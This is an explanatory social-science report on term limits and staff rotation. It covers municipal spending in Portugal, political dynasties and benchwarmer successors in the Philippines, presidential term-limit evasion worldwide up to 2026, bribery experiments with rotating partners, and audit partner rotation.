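Two studies of how Portugal's reform affected municipal budgets agree on what happened but explain it differently. *Candid Lame Ducks* (Lopes da Fonseca, 2016) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. It covered 278 mainland municipalities, 150 of which had a mayor who could not run again in 2013. In those towns, routine spending fell by 3.6 percent relative to the others. The property tax rate, which towns could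 set between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, fell by 0.013 percentage points.

Right-leaning mayors accounted for these cuts, and Lopes da Fonseca argues that laziness would have affected left- and right-leaning mayors equally. On this reading, right-leaning mayors had been spending more than they thought right to please voters, and stopped when they no longer needed votes. This is the truthfulness effect that Smart and Sturm predicted. It would also explain why Democratic governors in the United States spent more as lame ducks, if voters there prefer lower spending than those governors do.

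Veiga and Veiga (2019), in *The Effects of Electoral Incentives on Fiscal Policy*, also found that revenue and spending fell under mayors who could not run again. They attribute most of the fall to a lack of effort, since these mayors started fewer investment projects and obtained fewer grants from the central government, especially in election years. Both accounts may be correct, because they concern different parts of the budget. A conservative mayor might cut the payroll out of conviction and also neglect a tedious grant application for a new school.

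The studies partly agree on one benefit of the limit. Mayors often spend more just before an election to impress voters, and an earlier working paper by Veiga and Veiga (2016) found this most common among experienced mayors who could run again. Lame ducks did it less, except perhaps in towns where the mayor resigned early and a deputy took over. Of Lopes da Fonseca's 150 mayors, 24 resigned, and in 20 of those towns the deputy then ran for mayor.

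### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Ferraz and Finan compare first and last terms under a single rule, Coviello and Gagliarducci compare long and short service, and Tsur compares states with strict and loose rules. Their findings could all be true in the same country, because a stricter limit puts more lame ducks in office but also removes long-serving mayors with costly connections.

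Differences in what officials do next may matter as much as the limit itself. Almost half of the Italian mayors who reached the limit moved straight to another post in the same administration, and 97 of the 150 Portuguese mayors stayed in politics or public administration. In Brazil, about 13 percent of the second-term mayors who won in 2000 ran for state or national office after their terms ended, and about 5 percent won. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the Brazilian count leaves out local posts, but they suggest that term-limited mayors in Brazil more often had no future political career to protect.

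A term limit removes the fear of losing an election, which matters most where a corrupt official has little else to fear. A limit is therefore most likely to increase theft in towns with competitive elections but no prosecutor or local press, like those where Ferraz and Finan found their widest gaps. Where courts are active, as Dahis and colleagues suggest they were in Brazil from 2005 to 2012, a limit removes less of the deterrent against theft.

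The effect of a last term also depends on the type of corruption. A mayor needs little help to empty a municipal account or bill for a road that was never built, and in a last term he has no re-election to lose by doing so. Schemes that require officials and contractors to trust one another for years become harder to sustain as the official's exit approaches, which may be why Portuguese public servants offended less. But most of the raw difference between first-term and second-term mayors in Brazil came from rigged procurement, which usually needs a partner. One reason may be that some partners are relatives, like the mayor's brother in the Itapetinga school lunch case, and family ties outlast a term in office.

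The largest remaining gap in the evidence is what would happen without any limit. Ferraz and Finan note that they cannot estimate how Brazilian mayors would behave in a third term, or if they could run indefinitely. The Italian auctions suggest that costs would keep rising with each term, but few mayors in that sample had served more than three terms.

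## Does power leave with the officeholder?

Researchers who study corruption usually track individual officials, so they count a mayor as gone even when his wife succeeds him. Querubin tracked both individuals and families in the Philippines, and the measured effect of the same term limit differs greatly between the two.

### How Philippine families outlast the limit

From 1946 until 1972, Philippine congressmen and governors served four-year terms and could run again without limit. President Ferdinand Marcos then declared martial law and closed Congress. After his fall, the 1987 constitution cut the term to three years and limited politicians to three consecutive terms. A politician who reaches the limit may run for a different office immediately, or for the same one after sitting out a single term. The constitution also required the state to prohibit political dynasties "as may be defined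 by law", which left the definition to Congress. Marcos's son and daughter later held office in Ilocos Norte.

Families have used these openings to field stand-ins and swap offices. Antonio Cuenco, a congressman from Cebu City, reached the limit in 1998. His wife Nancy won the seat, then left politics in 2001 so that he could return for another nine years. Philippine journalists call such a stand-in a benchwarmer. In the province of Camiguin, Congressman Pedro Romualdo became governor in 1998 while his son Jurdin took his seat in Congress. When both reached the limit in 2007, they swapped jobs.

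The limit even helped some families gain more offices. Jose Zubiri Jr. of Bukidnon held a seat in Congress until 1998, when his son Juan succeeded him. Jose became governor in 2001. When Juan reached his own limit in 2007, he moved up to the national Senate and his brother took the seat in Congress, which left three Zubiris in office instead of one.

To find out how common this was, Querubin collected the names of 6,920 candidates in 14 elections for Congress and for governor between 1946 and 2007. Filipinos carry their mother's family name as well as their father's, and many married women add their husband's, so shared names within a province reveal most family ties. Unrelated people in a province seldom share a surname, because in 1849 a Spanish governor gave officials a catalogue of 61,000 surnames and had each town draw on a different set.

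The data cover 218 congressmen whom term limits barred from reelection. Relatives won 87 of their seats, or 40 percent. Among 73 governors in the same position, 29 moved straight to Congress or the Senate and 21 handed the governorship to a relative; 11 of them did both.

### Counting persons and counting families

These counts don't measure the limit's effect, because relatives also succeed politicians who retire by choice. Querubin therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison. Incumbents in a third consecutive term faced a limit after 1987 but not before 1972, while incumbents in a second term could run again in both periods. If half of each group stayed in power before 1972, and 60 percent of second-termers and 10 percent of third-termers did after 1987, the estimated effect of the limit would be a fall of 50 percentage points.

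The table gives the actual estimates. "Any top office" means a seat in Congress, a seat in the Senate or a provincial governorship.

| Who holds what after the next election | Effect on congressmen (points) | Effect on governors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent, in the same office | −56 | −64 |
| The incumbent, in any top office | −47 | −23 |
| The incumbent or a relative, in the same office | −25 | −36 |
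| The incumbent or a relative, in any top office | −15 | −5 |

The first line mostly confirms that the authorities enforced the rule. Counting other offices shrinks the effect by about 65 percent for governors but by less than 20 percent for congressmen. Most provinces contain several congressional districts, so a departing governor can choose the most favorable one, while several departing congressmen may have to compete for a single governorship. Counting relatives in the same office removes about half of the effect for both groups.

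The effect of term limits on governors nearly vanishes when relatives and other offices are both included. The effect on congressmen is 73 percent smaller than the effect on the individual, and 82 percent smaller without the city districts, whose representatives usually run for mayor, an office missing from the data. Neither final estimate is statistically significant, so chance alone could explain them.

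This doesn't prove that the limit had no effect on families. The figures are consistent with anything from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 3 for congressmen's families, and from a fall of 43 points to a rise of 34 for governors'. Two known errors in the estimates suggest that the true effect is closer to zero. First, a politician who becomes a mayor or vice-governor counts as having left power. Second, third-termers were probably weaker candidates after 1987, for reasons related to their challengers, and some would have lost even without a limit.

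The finding that congressmen's families escape the limit at the next election depends on which comparison one trusts. Terms used to be longer, so a third-term congressman before 1972 had served up to 12 years by the end of the term, compared with nine after 1987. When Querubin instead matched third-termers after 1987 with second-termers before 1972, the limit cut the probability that a congressman's family stayed in any top office by 34 percentage points, far too large a drop to attribute to chance. The effect on governors' families stayed near zero. However, this version also has to use first-term incumbents for comparison, and they may differ from veterans in ways unrelated to the limit.

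The results are clearer over a longer period. Term-limited congressmen were 32 percentage points less likely ever to return to a top office, so the rule seems to end some careers. The family's overall chance of ever holding such an office again rose by 1 point for congressmen and fell by 5 points for governors. The congressional estimate is fairly precise, with a plausible range from −11 to +13. The limit may therefore interrupt a congressional family's time in office for a term or two without removing the family from politics.

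The limit also did not bring in many people from outside the political families. After a congressman reached the limit, the probability that the next holder of the seat came from a political family was 18 percentage points higher, though the rise could just barely be due to chance. Some of these winners were the incumbent's relatives, and others belonged to rival families.

### Challengers who wait

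A term limit also affects elections in which the incumbent can still run. A strong candidate who wants to be governor can run now and probably lose, or wait a few years for the governor to leave. The wait is shortest when the governor is seeking a third and last term, so the incumbent should face the weakest opponents then.

Philippine incumbents became harder to unseat after 1987. Between 1946 and 1972, sitting congressmen won a vote share about 28 points higher than other candidates. Under the term limit, that lead grew to about 40 points, and governors' lead rose from 19 to 35. The share of new congressmen who went on to a third term doubled from 24 to 48 percent, and among governors it rose from 10 to 41 percent. Every race for Congress before martial law had at least two candidates, but 63 races after 1987 had only one.

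As a result, the average congressman served more terms with a limit than without one, 1.9 instead of 1.7. But the terms were shorter, so the average time in the job fell from nearly seven years to less than six. Voters removed fewer congressmen, and more left because they had reached the term limit.

The limit may not be the only cause. Between the two periods, television spread, members of Congress gained funds to spend in their districts, and a 1991 law gave local governments more power, any of which could help incumbents. Two of Querubin's findings fit better with the explanation that challengers wait for a seat to open. Congressmen used to do about 4 points worse in their second re-election bid than in their first, but after 1987 they did about 4 points better. Members of political families, who tend to be strong candidates, also rose from 18 to 26 percent of the contenders for open seats,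 while their share of the opponents facing a sitting congressman stayed at 15 percent.

This weakens one of the arguments for allowing a second or third term. If the best challengers wait until the seat is open to run, the threat of defeat that Barro relied on is weaker even in the early terms, and a governor can neglect the job with less risk.

### Wives and daughters as successors

The same family strategy unexpectedly raised the number of women in office. In 1988, 9 percent of Philippine towns had a female mayor. The share rose to 16 percent in 1998, the first year the limit forced mayors out, and to 21 percent in 2010.

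*Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) compares towns where the limit had just removed the mayor with towns where it had not, across more than 10,000 elections. Where the limit had removed the mayor, a woman was 17 percentage points more likely to run and about 10.5 points more likely to win. The two groups of towns had followed similar trends beforehand, so the limit is the likely cause. It applied in 42 percent of towns in 1998, so it would have raised the national share of female mayors by about 4.3 points, more than two thirds of the actual increase since the previous election.

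All of the gain went to relatives of former mayors. Women from outside political families became slightly more likely to run after a forced departure but no more likely to win. Women made up 15 percent of candidates from political families before the term limit began to remove mayors, and 45 percent in the races it opened up.

Labonne and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of the women seem to have been benchwarmers, holding the seat for someone else. Female relatives were three times as likely as male ones to serve a single term and then make way for the former mayor, and the effect on women's chances was much weaker one or two elections later. A mayor forced out in middle age may also have no son old enough to run, so his wife is the obvious candidate.

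Election records don't show who made the decisions while a relative held the seat. A wife who wins her husband's seat may follow his instructions or her own views. The records do show whether she stayed, and a relative who stays for three terms has probably become a politician in her own right, although the power remains in the family.

### The missing law against dynasties

The Philippine Congress never wrote the definition of a political dynasty that the constitution calls for. In *8 in every 10 district reps belong to dynasties*, Latoza and Miranda (2024) of the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism counted the House members a definition would affect. Political families also hold 20 of 24 Senate seats, 71 of 82 governorships and 113 of 149 city mayoralties, according to the centre's figures in Interaksyon's *CBCP calls for anti-dynasty law* (2026).

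On 16 September 2026 the Philippine Supreme Court ruled that Congress must pass a law against political dynasties, and that failing to do so for 39 years was a grave abuse of its discretion. The court left the content of the law to Congress. The House had already passed a bill in early June. Beltran (2026), in *Will Philippines’ new bill entrench the political dynasties it aims to curb?*, reports that it bars close relatives from holding elected posts in the same jurisdiction at the same time. One of the bill's two sponsors was the House majority leader, Sandro Marcos, the son of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., a former governor of Ilocos Norte.

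Marcos has defended the bill as the version that could get enough votes, not the strongest one (Orcullo, 2026, *Sandro*). Antonio Carpio, a retired Supreme Court justice, warned that it would entrench the dynasties further (Ong, 2026, *Dynasties ‘more entrenched’ in House bill*). The bill was still not law in mid-November. A citizens' initiative called Dapat Isa Lang ("there should be only one") is seeking a ban without waiting for Congress. The country's Catholic bishops support it, as do business groups (Desiderio, 2026, *Business groups back people’s initiative vs dynasties*).

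A ban on relatives holding office at the same time would probably have stopped Pedro and Jurdin Romualdo from being governor and congressman of Camiguin in the same years. It would not have affected the Cuencos, who took turns in a single seat. Unless the law also stops relatives from succeeding one another, families that hold two offices at once could switch to taking turns in one.

### American state legislatures

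Few American state legislators can pass a seat to a relative, but their party may still keep it when they leave. Querubin cites research by Bruce Cain, John Hanley and Thad Kousser on 15 states that introduced limits between 1990 and 2000. More members left and more seats were contested, but the contests were no closer and seats did not change party more often. Challengers in the United States also seem to have waited for sitting members to leave, since fewer people ran against them and those who did had less political experience.

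The larger change was in who held power over policy. John Carey, Richard Niemi and Lynda Powell surveyed state legislators for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (1998) and found that limits moved influence away from majority-party leaders and towards governors, and possibly towards legislative staff. A 2002 survey, taken after limits had begun to remove members, also found that legislatures had lost influence to the executive. Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) used state budgets to show that legislatures under limits had become weaker in bargaining with the governor.

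Inexperience is the most likely reason. Suppose a governor's office proposes to cut a hospital programme and says this will save $40 million. A committee chair with 15 years in the job may remember that the same cut saved half as much last time. A chair in her third year has to ask the agency that wrote the proposal, the committee's staff or the hospitals' lobbyists.

Surveys of influence record opinions, and legislators may overrate whoever frustrated them most recently. The budget evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on opinions. But a governor can gain power relative to a legislature for reasons other than term limits, such as a fiscal crisis, and states did not adopt limits at random.

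The effect of legislative term limits depends partly on who gains the influence that legislators lose. Most American governors are term-limited and answer to voters, so a governor who gains at the legislature's expense must still leave office. A budget director or a committee's chief of staff may stay for thirty years, and voters cannot remove either of them. To the extent that influence moves to these people, term limits give more power to those who stay longest, even though the limits were meant to prevent long tenure in power.

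Term limits could either strengthen or weaken lobbyists. New members depend more on outsiders for information, which helps lobbyists who know the subject. But lobbyists also rely on long relationships with particular legislators, and term limits cut these short. Limits would hurt firms that relied on a few powerful committee chairs, but might help those that can afford to brief a hundred newcomers.

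### Is the Philippines a special case?

The Philippine results come from a country where political families perform many of the functions that parties perform elsewhere. Querubin argues that a family name there acts as a brand. Voters know what to expect from a Romualdo, and the family has a reason to protect its reputation because another member will run later. Strong families keep parties weak, which leaves voters relying on families.

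The later careers of term-limited mayors in Italy and Portugal suggest that politicians often keep some kind of post even without dynasties. But these careers are weaker evidence of lasting power than the Philippine family records, because a former mayor on the town council may run the town through a loyal successor or may have only one vote among twenty. To tell which is true, a researcher would need to know whether the same contractors kept winning contracts and the same officials kept their posts.

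### When a new person means a change of power

In earlier work, Querubin compared Filipinos who narrowly won their first election with others who narrowly lost. The winners were four times as likely to have relatives in office later. Luck largely decides such close races, so holding office must itself help to create a dynasty. A newcomer who wins an open seat under the Philippine limit has up to nine years to build a dynasty, as the previous family did.

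The effect of a term limit therefore depends largely on whether officials can pass on the advantages they build up. An official can't hand over a gift for speeches, but can pass land, a payroll of grateful employees and control over government jobs to a son or a trusted deputy. In some Philippine provinces, officials can also pass on the means of violence. Querubin argues that the Philippine term limit failed because it didn't remove these sources of power, and that the dynastic politicians who helped write the constitution probably foresaw this.

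A limit is more likely to disperse power when hiring and contracts follow rules that an outgoing governor can't bend for a chosen successor. It also helps if someone outside the governor's circle has the means to compete for the open seat, which usually requires a party or another organisation willing to back an unknown candidate. In a legislature, the remaining members need enough time and independent advice to check what the executive tells them. A twelve-year limit in one chamber leaves room for a chair who has seen several budgets, but a six-year limit does not.

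The wording of the rule also matters, as the Romualdos' case shows. A lifetime limit on service in Congress would have kept Pedro from returning there in 2007, but would not have stopped Jurdin from becoming governor. A ban on relatives holding office together would have left the family with one post instead of two from 1998. Only a law that also barred relatives from succeeding each other could have ended the family's hold on both. Even then, the voters of Camiguin might have chosen a different dynasty.

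## Do rulers obey limits on their own terms?

Philippine governors found ways around their term limit but could not change it. A president with enough influence over the legislature, the courts or the election calendar can often change the limit, but most presidents who reach one leave on time.

### How often leaders overstay

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, compared written constitutions with the careers of 644 heads of state who had faced a term limit since 1875. Nearly half never reached the limit, usually because they lost an election or were overthrown in a coup. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, covered 106 countries, but only from 2000 to August 2018.

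| | Ginsburg and colleagues | Versteeg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Times a leader reached the limit | 352 | 234 |
| Attempts to stay | 89 (25%) | 60 (26%) |
| Successful attempts | 71 | 40 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 80% | 67% |
| Successes as a share of all who reached the limit | 20% | 17% |

The rates are similar, but the conclusions are not. Ginsburg and colleagues call limits surprisingly effective, while Versteeg and colleagues call evasion very common. (They put the share of leaders who tried to stay at one-third, but their own counts give 26 percent.)

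Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different countries. In the older data, 9 percent of leaders who took office in a democracy overstayed (15 of 160), compared with 29 percent elsewhere (56 of 192). When Versteeg and colleagues leave out the strongest democracies, they find that about half of leaders tried to stay. Limits therefore fail most often where presidents face the fewest other checks.

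The older success rate is probably too high, because historical sources seldom record a plan that a president quietly dropped. Ginsburg and colleagues found 18 failed attempts in about 135 years, while Versteeg and colleagues found 20 in less than 19 years. The newer count also includes presidents who tried to keep ruling through a stand-in, whom the older one mostly misses. Deciding who is a stand-in takes some judgement, since every outgoing president prefers some successors to others.

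### Five ways to stay

Every president in the newer study looked for a legal way to stay in office rather than simply ignoring the constitution. The table shows the main method each one used.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Obtaining a favourable court ruling | 6 | 5 |
| Ruling through a stand-in successor | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution | 5 | 5 |
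| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

An amendment appeals to rulers because it makes a longer stay lawful. In Rwanda in 2015, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again. Both chambers approved the amendment by the required three-quarters majority, and more than 98 percent of voters approved it in a referendum. It let Kagame run for one more seven-year term and then two five-year terms, so he could stay until 2034. Later presidents may serve only ten years.

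All 16 amendments that proposed to abolish the limit passed, but 11 of the 15 that proposed to add one term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because strong presidents ask for abolition and weaker ones ask for a single extra term. Similar differences between presidents could affect the results throughout the table, since presidents choose the method they expect to work.

A new constitution lets a president argue that earlier terms no longer count. Peru's old constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, and in 1993 voters approved a new constitution that allowed two consecutive terms. He won again in 1995, then claimed that his first term had not counted and ran again in 2000.

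Courts can remove a limit without any vote. In October 2009 the constitutional chamber of Nicaragua's Supreme Court declared the country's limit unconstitutional, and President Daniel Ortega won the next three elections. Judges in Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia all relied partly on the right to vote in the American Convention on Human Rights. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets that treaty, rejected that argument in 2021, advising that unlimited re-election is not a human right.

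The best-known stand-in is Dmitry Medvedev. Russia's constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term in 2008, so he backed Medvedev for president, became prime minister and kept control of the government. Putin returned as president in 2012. Few other leaders have kept power through a stand-in. Kenya's Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor in 2002, but the senior colleagues he had passed over joined the opposition and defeated Kenyatta. The only other success in the table is Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan, who died within two months of handing the presidency to his son. Family succession, which is common in Philippine local politics, can also backfire. When Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe favoured his wife as his successor, his own party turned against him, and he lost power in 2017.

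Presidents who delay an election usually cite a crisis. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan began a five-year term in 2000, but the country held no presidential election in 2005, during the war in Darfur and the peace settlement with the south. It held one in 2010, under a new constitution that restarted the count of his terms. Al-Bashir could then claim a right to stay until 2020, but the army removed him in 2019.

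### The record up to 2026

El Salvador combined several of these methods. Its constitution barred a president from serving consecutive terms. In May 2021 the legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements ruled that September that Bukele could run again, and he won in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit by 57 votes to 3. It also lengthened the term from five to six years and moved the next election from 2029 to 2027. An earlier reform had removed the requirement that a second, newly elected legislature approve amendments, so the whole change took one day and opponents had almost no time to organise.

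Bukele's case is hard to reconcile with the view of Ginsburg and colleagues that a term limit works like a default rule, which a leader with enough support may lawfully change. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil fits that view well. He obtained an amendment in the 1990s, served one extra term and left. Bukele also had broad support and used an amendment, but he was in office to sign it only because his allies had replaced the judges who could have enforced the old rule.

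Togo got around its presidential term limit by making the presidency unimportant. A 2024 constitution moved executive power to a new post with no term limit, and President Faure Gnassingbé took that post in May 2025.

Recent counts of sitting leaders can make evasion look more common than it is. Grothe and Vaughan count 36 current heads of state who changed the rules or benefited from a change. A leader who overstays can remain on such a list for decades, while one who leaves on time never appears on it.

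In August 2026, Donald Trump called the United States law against a third term "very strong" but did not rule out running, according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked, while calling law 'very strong'* (2026). Shortly before the November midterm elections, he said he would like to run again but that the Twenty-Second Amendment prevented it, according to Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*. These remarks would not count as an attempt under Versteeg and colleagues' definition, which requires a leader to take some concrete step. Changing the amendment would require three-quarters of the states to agree. Some legal scholars see a loophole, because the amendment bars a person from being *elected* president more than twice but may not stop a former president from succeeding to the office from the vice presidency.

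Hinting at another term can make a president less of a lame duck, even if the limit holds, because potential successors are afraid to start campaigning. A professor told Roll Call that Franklin Roosevelt's hedging about a third term kept other Democrats "frozen" in 1940.

### What stops an incumbent

Anyone can tell when a president breaks a term limit, which is not true of most constitutional rules, so opponents who agree on little else can all object at the same moment. Of the 15 failed amendments that Versteeg and colleagues studied, 12 failed because of unexpected resistance, mostly from the public. Authoritarian presidents are prone to underestimating resistance because people who fear them hide their real opinions.

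In Burkina Faso, President Blaise Compaoré seemed to have enough votes in 2014 to extend his 27 years in power. Some of his allies had already left to form an opposition party. Tens of thousands of people then protested and burned down the parliament building, and the army forced him to resign. But protest alone is often not enough. Cameroon's government killed dozens of people during unrest in 2008 and still abolished its presidential term limit. Protest seems to work best when some of the president's own allies also abandon him.

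Members of that coalition have their own reasons to want a new president. In 2002 Malawi's parliament came within three votes of abolishing the limit for President Bakili Muluzi. Eight members of his party had campaigned against the proposal. He then asked for just one more term, but support fell further, partly because some business owners hoped to win more government contracts under someone else. In Zambia in 2001, President Frederick Chiluba dropped a similar plan after his party turned against him.

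A party may enforce a term limit so that its other leaders get a turn. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held the presidency for about seventy years, but each president had to leave after six. The limit helped the party survive, because ambitious politicians could wait for promotion instead of rebelling.

Courts have a poor record of enforcing term limits, mainly because presidents often control them. In the newer study, courts helped the incumbent in 30 percent of the successful attempts to evade the limits. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped an amendment. It had allowed President Álvaro Uribe a second term in 2005, but in 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third, partly because a third term would have let him appoint too many of the officials meant to check him. Uribe was very popular, yet he accepted the ruling. When Niger's court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja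 in 2009, he replaced the judges.

Two later rulings make courts look somewhat better. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, which Guyana's government does not control, overruled Guyanese judges and upheld the country's term limit. In 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council rejected President Macky Sall's postponement of the election to choose his successor. Senegal voted in March, and an opposition candidate won.

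Foreign pressure has rarely made rulers obey term limits. West African governments suspended Niger from their regional bloc over Tandja's plan, and the United States and the European Union froze aid, but he stayed until soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. The United States and the European Union also criticised Pierre Nkurunziza of Burundi for seeking a third term in 2015, but he survived a coup attempt and won an election that his rivals boycotted.

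Relying on soldiers to enforce a limit is risky. The Honduran army flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in 2009 because he proposed a referendum that might have led to changing the limit. Many countries refused to recognise the government that won the next election. Less than six years later, the Honduran Supreme Court abolished the limit.

### Life after office

A president's decision to leave also depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose another term is worth 100 to a president, a safe retirement 75 and prison nothing. An attempt to stay succeeds two times in three and leads to prison if it fails, so it is worth about 67. A president who is sure of a safe retirement will leave. But if there is a 30 percent chance of prison after leaving on time, leaving is worth only 52.5, and the president will try to stay.

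Ginsburg and colleagues therefore suggest offering departing leaders immunity, asylum or other guarantees of safety. Honours and money may also help. France gives former presidents a seat on its Constitutional Council, and the Mo Ibrahim Foundation offers African leaders who govern well and step down $5 million, plus $200,000 a year for life, though such sums matter little to someone who controls a country's oil. Ginsburg and colleagues also think Peru was wrong to have Fujimori extradited for trial in 2007, because a later president who overstayed would see what happened to him and refuse to leave.

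One objection to immunity is that it rewards misconduct. For a lame duck, the threat of prosecution may be the only restraint left. Ginsburg and colleagues concede that Fujimori's trial might discourage later presidents from overstaying. The threat of prison deters presidents who have not yet committed a crime, but it gives those who have a reason to cling to power. Pardoning a president who has committed crimes also weakens the deterrent for those who have not.

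The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. Versteeg and colleagues cite the political scientist Alexandre Debs, who found that leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment. In January 2020 Burundi's parliament voted to give Nkurunziza about $530,000 and a villa when he retired, and he did not run in that May's election. But he had promised in 2018 to leave, so the money may not have changed his mind. It also went to a man who had already overstayed once. In Peru, the three presidents who completed full terms after Fujimori all left on time, although prosecutors later pursued each of them.

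Promises of safety are also unreliable, because a successor can break them. After Chiluba gave up on a third term, he helped choose Zambia's next president, Levy Mwanawasa. Within a year, parliament had stripped Chiluba of his immunity so that he could face corruption charges. A narrower promise, such as the forfeitable pension that Barro mentioned, might be easier to defend. It would keep some of the deterrent, but it offers nothing to leaders who have already committed serious crimes, and they have the most to fear from leaving office.

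Rulers might also leave more readily if they can return later. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that makes them sit out a term than one that bans them for life. Rivals can also grow stronger during the break. Peru has had a rule of this kind since Fujimori's fall, which may help explain why his successors left on time. Russia had one too, and Putin obeyed it in 2008, but his rivals gained little from the break because he was still running the government.

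## Does compulsory rotation work for officials and auditors who are not elected?

Customs officers and auditors usually can't rewrite the rule that rotates them, because someone else sets and enforces it, whereas a president may be able to rewrite his own term limit. Rotating unelected people also avoids a complication in the evidence on mayors, which is that a term limit removes a mayor's reason to please voters. Customs officers never had to please voters. An officer who is moved to another port after three years mainly loses her relationships with local traders and her knowledge of their cargo. The public benefits if those traders were bribing her, but it loses out if she had learned to spot their false invoices.

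### A bribery game with changing partners

Governments often introduce rotation just after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway, so it is hard to isolate the effect of rotation. After the German federal government ordered regular rotation in sensitive jobs, Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) avoided this problem by testing rotation in a laboratory.

Students in Bonn played 30 rounds of a bribery game for money, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round a player in the role of a firm could offer a player in the role of an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers. If the official accepted, the official received three times the amount offered. The official then made either an honest decision or one that helped the firm and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other players in the session. Every accepted bribe also carried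 a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose everything they had earned and drop out.

| What happens in the round | Firm earns | Official earns | Other 16 players lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, harmful decision | 48 | 48 | 48 in total |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |

The firm and the official each gain 12 talers from the corrupt deal, but the official gains even more by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly. A firm that expects this won't pay unless it can punish the official by withholding the next bribe. In theory, that threat should fail even when the same two people play every round. Everyone knows that round 30 is the last, so the firm has no next bribe to withhold and shouldn't pay in that round. That removes the threat in round 29, and so on back to the first round, as in Ferejohn's argument about last terms.

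In practice, fixed pairs cooperated often. Firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round, and officials made the harmful decision in 43.3 percent of rounds. When Abbink drew new pairs at random in every round, the average offer fell by 44 percent, to 1.65 talers, and the share of harmful decisions fell by 67 percent, to 14.3 percent. Harmful decisions fell further than bribes because officials also became less likely to return the favour when a firm offered a bribe.

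Later experiments support the main result, though firms did not always respond in the same way. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Just as many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

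The conditions in these games favor rotation. Abbink's players met in anonymous pairs that changed every round, whereas a building inspector who moves every five years may handle dozens of applications from one developer before leaving. The next inspector may also learn from colleagues which developers pay bribes. Some corruption needs no lasting relationship. Abbink points out that cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the right to host the Olympics, although each city was buying a single decision.

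### Who decides where officials go

The experiment assigned officials at random. In a real civil service, somebody chooses who goes where and can use that choice to reward or punish officials.

India's politicians have few ways to influence senior officials other than transferring them. They do not recruit members of the Indian Administrative Service, the country's elite civil service, and cannot dismiss them, demote them or change their pay (Dongre, 2010). Iyer and Mani (2012) found in *Traveling Agents* that politicians control officials by moving them frequently between more and less important posts. For example, an officer who refuses to favour a minister's contractor might keep the same rank and salary but be sent to run an obscure training institute.

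Highly skilled officers faced fewer political transfers, and their posts varied less in importance, presumably because politicians also need work done well. But officers can also get important posts through political loyalty, and Iyer and Mani argue that they choose early on whether to invest in skill or loyalty. An officer who expects to move every year has less reason to learn about irrigation in one district and more reason to build ties with a party.

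Iyer and Mani (2007), in *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?*, found that transfers were also significantly more common in election years. Monthly data show that most of the increase came after the election, when the incoming government made its own appointments. This suggests that governments were not mainly trying to influence the vote by putting friendly officials in place beforehand.

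India's transfers show that moving officials can break their ties to local businesses while making them more dependent on whoever assigns the posts. Because these transfers are discretionary, they don't show what a fixed three-year rotation would do. A fixed schedule would remove only part of the dependence, since a minister who can't decide when an officer moves may still decide where the officer goes. Drawing lots among qualified officers would remove the rest, but would sometimes give officers posts outside their expertise.

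### Changing the audit partner

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks a company's published accounts. The company's managers have a large say in whether to hire the auditor again, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to go easy on them.

Regulators can require a company to change either the partner who leads its audit or the whole audit firm. A new partner from the same firm inherits its files, methods and most of the team. A competing firm that takes over has to learn the client's business from the beginning, and it has no reason to protect the previous auditor's reputation. Since the Enron scandal, American rules have required a lead partner to leave a client after five years and stay away for five more, but an audit firm can keep the client indefinitely.

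Partner rotation might improve audits even before it happens, because the outgoing partner knows that a successor will read the files. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found evidence of this in China, according to ACCA (2018), an international body for accountants. Partners required more adjustments (corrections made before a company publishes its accounts) in their last year before a forced rotation, and their successors required more in the year after it. The successors did not reverse the earlier adjustments, so the departing partners had probably found real errors.

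Rotation doesn't always end an audit partner's relationship with a company. Chinese rules allow the partner to return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found returns more likely at companies where the replacement had required larger adjustments near the end of the two years. Managers who disliked a strict auditor may have wanted the old one back. If so, the replacement held the position until the old partner could return, much as some politicians' wives in the Philippines held seats until their husbands could run again.

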